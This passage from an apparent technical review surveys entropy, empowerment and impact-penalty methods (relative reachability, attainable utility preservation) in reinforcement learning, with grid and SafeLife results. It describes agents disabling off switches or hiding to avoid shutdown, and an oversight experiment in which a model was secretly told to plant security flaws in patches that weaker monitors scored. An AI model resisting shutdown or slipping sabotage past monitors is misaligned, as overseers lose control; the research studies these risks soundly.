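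The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three joints that gets rewards for moving forward and staying upright. The researchers trained both machines without noise, then added random disturbances to every action and counted the episodes without a failure. They trained 25 agents at each temperature and tested each agent for 100 episodes. The table gives the average success rates at four of the ten temperatures. At a noise level of 2 for the pendulum, or 1 for the hopper, the disturbance can be as large as the agent's strongest action.

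| Temperature α | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum results are clear, although the benefit levels off at the highest temperatures. The hopper results are noisier, with success rates varying widely between training runs at the same temperature. At α = 1.0, the hopper agents failed in 11% of episodes even without any disturbance.

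As the temperature rose, the hopper also learned two ways of staying safe. In some runs it hopped forward slowly, and in others it stood still and collected only the reward for being upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, but the test measured only whether the robot fell, so a hopper that stood still could get a perfect score. They warn that a high temperature may prevent an agent from completing its task.

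The link between entropy and robustness was observed in simulations that disturbed only the agent's actions. These simulations did not include sensor failures or unexpected loads on the robot.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Massiani and colleagues add entropy to a reward, whereas *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) drops the reward. It proposes that an agent's only aim should be to make its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. Food and safety then matter to the agent only because it needs them to keep moving. The paper presents this as both a theory of animal behaviour and a method for artificial agents.

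The agent scores more for a path that it was less likely to take. On average, its score from state s is

V(s) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)]

Here H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only this kind of measure meets three conditions: a rarer path counts for more, the amount changes smoothly with the path's probability, and the total for a path equals the sum of its parts. With β = 0, the objective equals that of Massiani and colleagues with the reward set to zero.

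Death is an absorbing state with a single action, "stay". An agent there has no choice to make and nothing changes, so its future entropy is zero. This gives the agent a reason to survive without any reward for surviving. In a world where every action has one outcome, with α = 1 and β = 0, the best achievable score satisfies

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(γ V(T(s, a)))

and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(γ V(T(s, a))). Suppose one of its two actions is fatal and the other leads to a life with two harmless actions at every step. With γ = 0.9, the second action leads to a state worth 6.93, so the agent takes it exp(0.9 × 6.93) ≈ 512 times as often as the fatal one. It chooses death about 0.2% of the time. With γ = 0.99 the probability is practically zero, because the agent has much more future to lose.

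This tendency to stay alive depends on how the designer models death. The agent that fell off the unfenced cliff still had four useless actions afterwards, so maximizing entropy alone did not lead it to avoid falling. If the designer gives a wrecked or switched-off robot only one action, the agent avoids being wrecked or switched off.

It also depends on using absolute entropy. Many reinforcement learning methods instead penalize an agent for departing from a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the agent's score in each state is H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of available actions. The subtraction cancels the advantage of having more actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent that maximizes only this score moves at random and ignores absorbing states.

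They compared this agent with others that received conventional rewards. One test used a grid with four rooms, each with a little food in a corner. The agent lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. The maximum occupancy agent stored up energy and explored all four rooms, but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source. In another grid, the maximum occupancy agent played a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It learned to lure the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

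To make these comparisons fair, the researchers added random actions to the rewarded agents until they lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agents. The results therefore show that an agent can behave in varied ways and still survive, but not that varied behaviour makes it safer. The balancing test, in which a cart had to keep a hinged pole within 36 degrees of upright, suggests that varied behaviour adds risk. The rewarded agent held the pole nearly vertical, far from failure, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe such behaviour as lively and somewhat risky.

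The pendulum agents of Massiani and colleagues stayed closer to upright when trained with more entropy, which looks like the opposite result. However, the systems differ, and so does the way the agents choose actions. Massiani and colleagues tested their agents using only the most likely action, whereas a maximum occupancy agent samples its actions from the whole policy.

Another problem with the β term is that it counts changes the agent doesn't control. The researchers made the controls unreliable on one half of the cart's track. With a higher β, the agent spent more time on that half, and sometimes survived for a much shorter time as a result. In the four-room grid, they made one room "noisy", so the agent jumped at random there whatever it did. Agents with a high β were drawn to this room, although far-sighted agents avoided it because they couldn't reliably get food there.

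The same term produced what the researchers call a basic form of altruism. An agent shared its grid with a randomly moving pet and could open or close the pet's fence. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. But the pet mattered only because its position was part of the agent's state and hard to predict, so an inanimate object moving at random would have had the same effect.

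### Empowerment as channel capacity

Empowerment counts only the changes an agent can both bring about and detect. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a utility function that would work for any agent without being adapted to each task. The paper defines empowerment as a channel capacity, a concept from information theory.

A telephone line is a channel. The caller puts in a signal, A, and the listener receives a possibly garbled version, Y. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y:

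I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

The capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information that the caller can achieve by choosing how often to send each signal. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is what the agent senses afterwards:

n-step empowerment = max over p(a_1, …, a_n) of I(A_1, …, A_n; Y)

The logarithms are usually to base 2, so the result is in bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show how this simplifies when each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. Knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y|A) = 0 and empowerment is the highest possible value of H(Y). The agent achieves this by making every reachable end state equally likely. If there are N such states, each has a probability of 1/N, and

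n-step empowerment = log₂ N

Take a robot on a large tiled floor with walls around the edge. It can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall has no effect. After two actions it can be on any square at most two steps away, so its empowerment depends on how many such squares there are:

| Position | Squares reachable in 1 step | Empowerment | Squares reachable in 2 steps | Empowerment |
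|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

There are 25 two-step sequences, but many end on the same square, and empowerment measures how many distinct squares they reach. This is why an agent that maximises empowerment leaves the corner, while the entropy-maximising agent in the cliff grid headed for a corner. For the same reason, adding a second button for "north" would raise Λ and the maximum entropy but not empowerment. In a 10 × 10 maze with the same five actions, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares.

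Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose a robot has two buttons, "left" and "right". If they always work, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If each sends the robot the wrong way 10% of the time, the uncertainty that remains after pressing a button is 0.47 bits, and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the direction is random whichever button it presses, empowerment is zero. Across these three cases, the β term of the maximum occupancy principle rises from 0 to 0.47 to 1 bit.

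These calculations assume that the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. If it can see where it is after each action, it can correct for noise. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the calculation that allows for this and never gives a lower value than the original.

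### What the agent can sense and how far it looks

Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as its actions, because effects that the agent can't sense don't count as options. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can sense where the box is, its empowerment is higher near the box, because there it can change the box's position as well as its own. If it can't sense the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, although it can still push the box.

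Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. With one step, an agent in a tiny cell can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided the walls are more than a step away. With 100 steps, an agent in the 10 × 10 maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one square to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has nothing left to gain.

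A longer horizon also takes much more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step ones. This limit affected an experiment in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, in which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put several kinds of agent in a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The corners are eight steps apart, but the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so it settled near one food source. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two. Its score for each state can be computed from the scores of neighbouring states, so a long horizon takes little computation, whereas empowerment has to be computed from scratch for each state.

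### Empowerment for the agent's own benefit

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) argue that evolution may have favoured organisms that seek empowerment. Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback during its life, so a general preference for having options could guide it where it has no specific instinct. They point out that sugar gives a nearby bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Salge and colleagues add that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, but they present the biological claim as a hypothesis that research on empowerment has not yet settled.

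Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a hinged pole and gave the cart no task. The cart could push left or right with a fixed force, and it sensed the angle of the pole after ten pushes. At each moment it chose the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. This was enough to make it balance the pole. When the pole was near upright, the cart could bring about many different final angles. Once the pole leaned past a critical angle, it fell whatever the cart did, and empowerment dropped to zero.

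The main attraction of empowerment as a safety measure is that, unlike Λ, it doesn't require a failure set. In the cart example, nobody had specified that a fallen pole was a failure. Salge and colleagues even equate zero empowerment with the agent's death. But empowerment doesn't always drop to zero when an agent is doomed. An aeroplane that has run out of fuel over the ocean can still turn left or right, so its empowerment over a short horizon may be high even though a crash is certain. Conversely, a robot stuck in a harmless pit is viable but may have zero empowerment.

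Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, so maximising it doesn't make the agent do much. In the four-room grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will not seek a goal its designer cares about unless the goal offers many options.

When several agents share a world, one agent's options can depend on another's. Salge and colleagues report that if every agent maximises its own empowerment, sometimes all of them end up with a lot of it, but in other cases one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. Some researchers have therefore proposed that artificial agents should maximise people's empowerment instead of their own.

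## Penalising lost options: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

An agent that only maximises its own options has no task to do. With an impact penalty, the agent keeps its task but pays for changing what remains possible. Its total reward at each step is

r(s_t, a_t) − λ · d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, and the deviation measure d is the size of the difference between the agent's state and the baseline. The weight λ, which is unrelated to the level λ in the discussion of viable actions, sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that a bad choice of either can make the agent misbehave.

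### Measuring the loss

Their measures start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of the expected value of γ_r^N

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a separate discount factor for reachability. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ_r = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the highest probability of ever getting there.

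The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which grows as the baseline becomes harder to reach. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent makes the baseline unreachable, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a slightly longer one by pushing the box sideways. After the longer route, the agent could push the box back, but would end up on the wrong side of the box. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, so both incur the same penalty and the agent takes the short one.

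Relative reachability looks at all states instead of just the baseline:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes the amount by which s has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and then averages these losses. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. Pushing it sideways rules out far fewer, so the agent takes the longer route.

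Suppose a room contains ten vases, which the robot can break but not mend. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases, and at first the robot can bring about all of them. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, so with γ_r = 1 this measure is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth adds only 0.001. The measure rises with each broken vase, but a robot that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others.

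They also considered penalising a drop in empowerment. But an agent that destroys a vase and gains as many new options as it lost has the same empowerment as before, so it would receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In another of their grids, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

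The starting-state baseline is the state the agent began in. It works well here because the vase was whole at the start. But an agent with this baseline also tries to prevent irreversible changes that it did not cause. When the belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, agents that used relative reachability with this baseline took the dish away, although doing so did not help with their task. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

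The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent that. On the vase belt, however, this baseline can cause offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every step. The agent therefore collects its 50 points, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

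Whether the agent does this depends on details of the measure. With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent receives no penalty for leaving the vase intact, because it can still reach every state it could have reached if the vase had broken. With discounting, it receives a small penalty, because breaking the vase would take a few steps. That penalty was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

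Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to avoid this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of the latest one. The agent receives the penalty for moving the vase only once, in the same step that it gets the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no penalty to escape.

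A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects, though. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has not broken anything yet. By the time the vase breaks, a broken vase is also what inaction would have produced. The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the agent's new state and another from the baseline state, and compares the two. Krakovna and colleagues compare the full predicted futures by replacing each reachability with a discounted average along the rollout:

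RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k R(s_k; x)

where s_k is the state k steps into the rollout from s. *Conservative Agency* compares the two rollouts at one later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

All of this assumes that doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task.

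### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Relative reachability was somewhat ad hoc, and Krakovna and a partly different group of co-authors later derived a similar measure from a simpler idea. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to carry out a randomly drawn future task:

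r_aux(s_T) = λ · D(s_T) · Σ_i F(i) V_i(s_T)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s_T) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal. In the simplest version, every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s_T) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step.

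This reward alone causes interference, since some future tasks involve the food that a person is about to eat. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then set off for the future task's goal, and the real agent gets credit only once both have arrived:

V_i(s_T, s′_T) = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

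N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs to complete a future task. If the task requires the sushi and the customer has eaten it in the reference agent's world, N′ is infinite, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

When every action has exactly one outcome, this removes the incentive to interfere, because max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′ and so the agent cannot earn more of the extra reward than it would by following the baseline policy. In this case, γ^max(N, N′) also equals γ^N′ minus the loss that relative reachability would count, so the two methods create the same incentives.

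Random events make it harder to isolate the agent's effects. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let that happen, but otherwise avoid breaking the vase itself. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened without it on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

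The table gives the average number of unwanted behaviours per episode in five grids. In the vase grid, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the coin grids, boxes block the way to two or three coins, which disappear when the agent collects them. The researchers used the highest λ that still let the agent do its task.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
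|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks with a baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start loses that reward as soon as it collects a coin, so it then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-task method avoided every unwanted behaviour, but it ran out of memory on the grid with three coins. The neural network could run on that grid but caused about one side effect per episode.

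*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* also recommends running the baseline policy from the start of the episode, which reverses Krakovna's earlier preference for the stepwise version. In its example, an agent must open the door of a house to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also leave the door open, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close the door. An agent that uses the baseline from the start of the episode compares its situation with never having left the house, so it has a reason to close the door.

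Offsetting can be useful, as when the agent closes the door, or harmful, as when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt and undoes its task. The proposed solution is to allow offsetting and write the task reward so that it protects the intended effect. For example, the designer could reward the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. The designer must then describe the intended result fully, but doesn't have to list every possible side effect.

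### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* measures options by goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R_1, …, R_n, which the agent uses only to measure what it could still achieve. The attainable utility Q_i(s, a) is the highest expected total of discounted reward R_i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) is defined by three formulas:

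Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward and R_AUP is the reward the agent maximises. Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, because doubling all of those rewards doubles both the penalty and the scale.

Suppose the delivery robot is three squares from its charger, with a vase on the next square. One auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step in which the vase is whole, and another pays 1 for every step the robot spends at the charger. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utilities are as follows:

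| Action | Vase reward | Charger reward | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the vase | 1 | 7.29 | 9.73 | 0.59 |
| Step aside, one square further from the charger | 10 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

With λ = 0.67, AUP penalises the robot 0.39 points for driving through the vase and 0.03 for stepping aside. Part of the penalty for driving through the vase comes from getting closer to the charger, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses.

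Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary reward per state and a penalty only for losses. Dividing by the scale still makes a difference in this case. In the room with ten vases, each breakage halves the number of combinations that the robot can still bring about. After the division, the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.5, however many the robot has already broken.

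The agent learns its attainable utilities by Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Whenever action a takes it from state s to state s′, it updates its estimate for each auxiliary reward:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + k · [R_i(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the value implied by the latest step and the old estimate. The learning rate k, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent calculates R_AUP from its current auxiliary estimates and uses the same rule to learn the value of each action under R_AUP. Turner and colleagues prove that all these estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which include repeatedly trying every action in every state.

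### Why AUP charges for gains

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses because of cases like the robot that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown. Compared with doing nothing and being switched off, hiding or disabling the off switch raises the robot's attainable utility. If only losses were penalised, the robot could do either without penalty and go on earning its task reward. AUP penalises any change, so it penalises everything the robot gains by staying on. It also penalises the robot for switching itself off when nobody asked it to.

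The penalty has to count gains, and its comparison also has to cover several steps. Turner and colleagues give an example with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The agent will be off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and being off is worth 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250 before scaling.

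A one-step comparison gives a far smaller figure. Attainable utility is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward as well as it can from the next step onwards, and an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch in the next. Turner and colleagues give the resulting penalty as 1, but by their own definitions it is 0, because an agent that disables the switch in the second step is never off.

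Inaction rollouts fix this by having the model predict what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing throughout. The agent is on at the end of the first rollout and off at the end of the second, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large. The penalty therefore gives an AUP agent a reason to accept shutdown only if the agent's model can predict that shutdown.

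Krakovna and colleagues warn, however, that penalising every change can discourage desirable changes more than penalising only losses would. If the delivery robot cleared a blocked corridor, for example, it would be penalised for all the places it could now reach more quickly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) goes back to penalising only negative effects, using the stepwise baseline. By the argument above, an agent with this design could avoid shutdown without penalty.

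### The five grid tasks

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grids:

- **Options:** reach the goal without pushing a crate into a corner.
- **Damage:** reach the goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** leave the off switch alone, even though the agent will then be off before it can reach the goal.
- **Offset:** rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.
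- **Interference:** reach the goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents received 1 point for doing the task. When scoring the results, the researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agents never observed this penalty. The default 30 auxiliary rewards each gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, so none was specifically about crates or people. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The exceptions were the agent without a penalty and a "model-free" AUP agent, which used the one-step comparison.

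| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
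| AUP, charge for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The last row differs from the first only in what the agent is penalised for, and it fails only the off-switch test. The inaction baseline fails only the offsetting test. The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests because it has no penalty to avoid by interfering or offsetting.

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised any change. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring options by goals. Auxiliary rewards have the advantage of requiring fewer calculations. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a thousand states, while AUP needs one set of attainable utilities for each auxiliary reward.

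Five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others. If the utilities were unrelated, a designer would need a huge number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate".

The results depended on the settings. At low values of γ, attainable utility depends so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that even moving incurs a large penalty. If λ is too small, the side effects return. If it is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent receives 1 − λ, a negative reward, for succeeding. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

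Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch task. With the inaction baseline, they too found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. With the starting-state baseline, all their agents left the switch alone, whereas the starting-state agent in *Conservative Agency* disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. The agent in *Conservative Agency* used a weight of λ = 0.67 and would have left the switch alone only with λ above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300 and kept whichever scored best on the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a score outside an experiment would have little need for an impact penalty.

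They also note that their finding about gains and losses did not hold in a different off-switch test, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. As with the maximum occupancy principle, whether the agent resists being switched off depends on how the designer models the shutdown.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, tried to derive the penalty from a model of how people correct an agent. In this model, the agent begins with a range of guesses about the true reward, and at each step there is a probability p that people tell it the answer. Until then, the best policy balances the average reward across the guesses against the agent's ability to pursue whichever reward people eventually reveal. The proper weight for that ability is

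λ = p / (1 − p)

which is the odds that the agent learns the true reward at any given step. With p = 0.1, for example, λ is about 0.11.

This formula implies that an agent should be less conservative if it expects correction later, since p / (1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p does. Turner concludes the opposite. Another theorem in the thesis supports the corrected reading, because it proves that the agent cannot do better than maximise the average reward as the expected time until correction grows without limit.

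This model can't justify penalising gains. Its ideal agent gets more reward by increasing its attainable utility, because the model assumes that people always succeed in telling it the true reward. Turner acknowledges that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it. The case for penalising any change therefore rests on a danger that the model leaves out. The thesis says that choosing a baseline, and choosing whether to penalise only losses or all changes, is still "more of an art than a science".

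Turner also tested whether AUP preserves an agent's ability to pursue goals it has never encountered. The agent followed its usual policy for ten steps in the Options or Damage grid, and Turner then scored how well it could pursue a new reward function from there. Across 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in Options, but only 49% of the time in Damage, where the median difference was close to zero. Turner could not explain the weaker result.

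AUP did much better with a reward function that expressed what the designer really wanted, leading by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. With the exact opposite of that reward function, it was only 2 points behind in Options and 20 in Damage. So in these grids, AUP preserved the agent's ability to pursue the designer's goal while barely reducing its ability to pursue the opposite one, but the benefit for an arbitrary goal was much less consistent.

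### A larger test: SafeLife

These grids had dozens of states, while *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a test with billions. The paper cautioned that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. In some tasks it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places, and in others for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are easy to wreck. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

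Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to four of these tasks. An agent could never learn to pursue a reward that gave each of billions of states its own random value. They therefore let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. After another million steps spent learning the attainable utility of that reward, the agent trained on its real task with the penalty

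λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

They dropped the scale and raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of unpenalised PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
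| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings produced just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%, and 98% of its reward. The results also varied with the levels in each training set. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on their training levels.

For comparison, they trained an agent with a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the start. It had fewer side effects than AUP on two of the static tasks, but it earned less reward, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. AUP has the advantage of penalising changes only lightly when the agent can easily undo them. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its attainable utility for any reward between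 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used here and k = 2, this bound is about 2, compared with a maximum possible difference of 33.

It is still unclear why a single auxiliary reward worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for most goals, so measuring any one goal will usually reveal the damage. But when they replaced the compressed number with a random combination of the pixels, the agent did well on only one of the four tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, whereas in the small grids adding rewards had reduced side effects. The agent was also sensitive to the penalty weight. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made it more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

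None of the four SafeLife tasks involved an off switch, and the penalty used the one-step comparison. The results therefore support AUP as a way to reduce damage to the surroundings, but they do not show whether it makes a larger agent accept shutdown.

### Replacing attainable utilities with overseers' scores

As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the futures that AUP and the future-task method protect are the agent's own options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but fill it with the judgements of outside overseers:

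Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|

Here q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for the action, and a_0 is a cautious default action. The overseers can be small language models, so nobody has to calculate attainable utilities. The system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's score. It raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm does not exceed the designer's target.

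They tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough patch. It wrote about half of the thorough patches under secret instructions to plant a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four randomly chosen files from the project. The quick patch, which never had a planted flaw, was the default.

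| Policy | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of planted flaws stayed close to or below their targets, but the overseers' scores seem to have contributed little. Ignoring the scores and choosing at random between the quick and the thorough patch, with the thorough one chosen just often enough to match the penalty's 5.0% rate of planted flaws, would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% with the penalty. At a flaw rate of 21.0%, the figures are 18.5% and 19.7%. Most of the control over the flaw rate came from adjusting λ, which requires finding out after every choice whether the patch contained a planted flaw.

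The absolute difference may be part of the reason. A patch that the overseers rate two points higher than the quick one gets the same penalty as a patch they rate two points lower. Penalizing gains had a purpose in the shutdown example, but here it counts against patches that the overseers consider cleaner and safer than the default.

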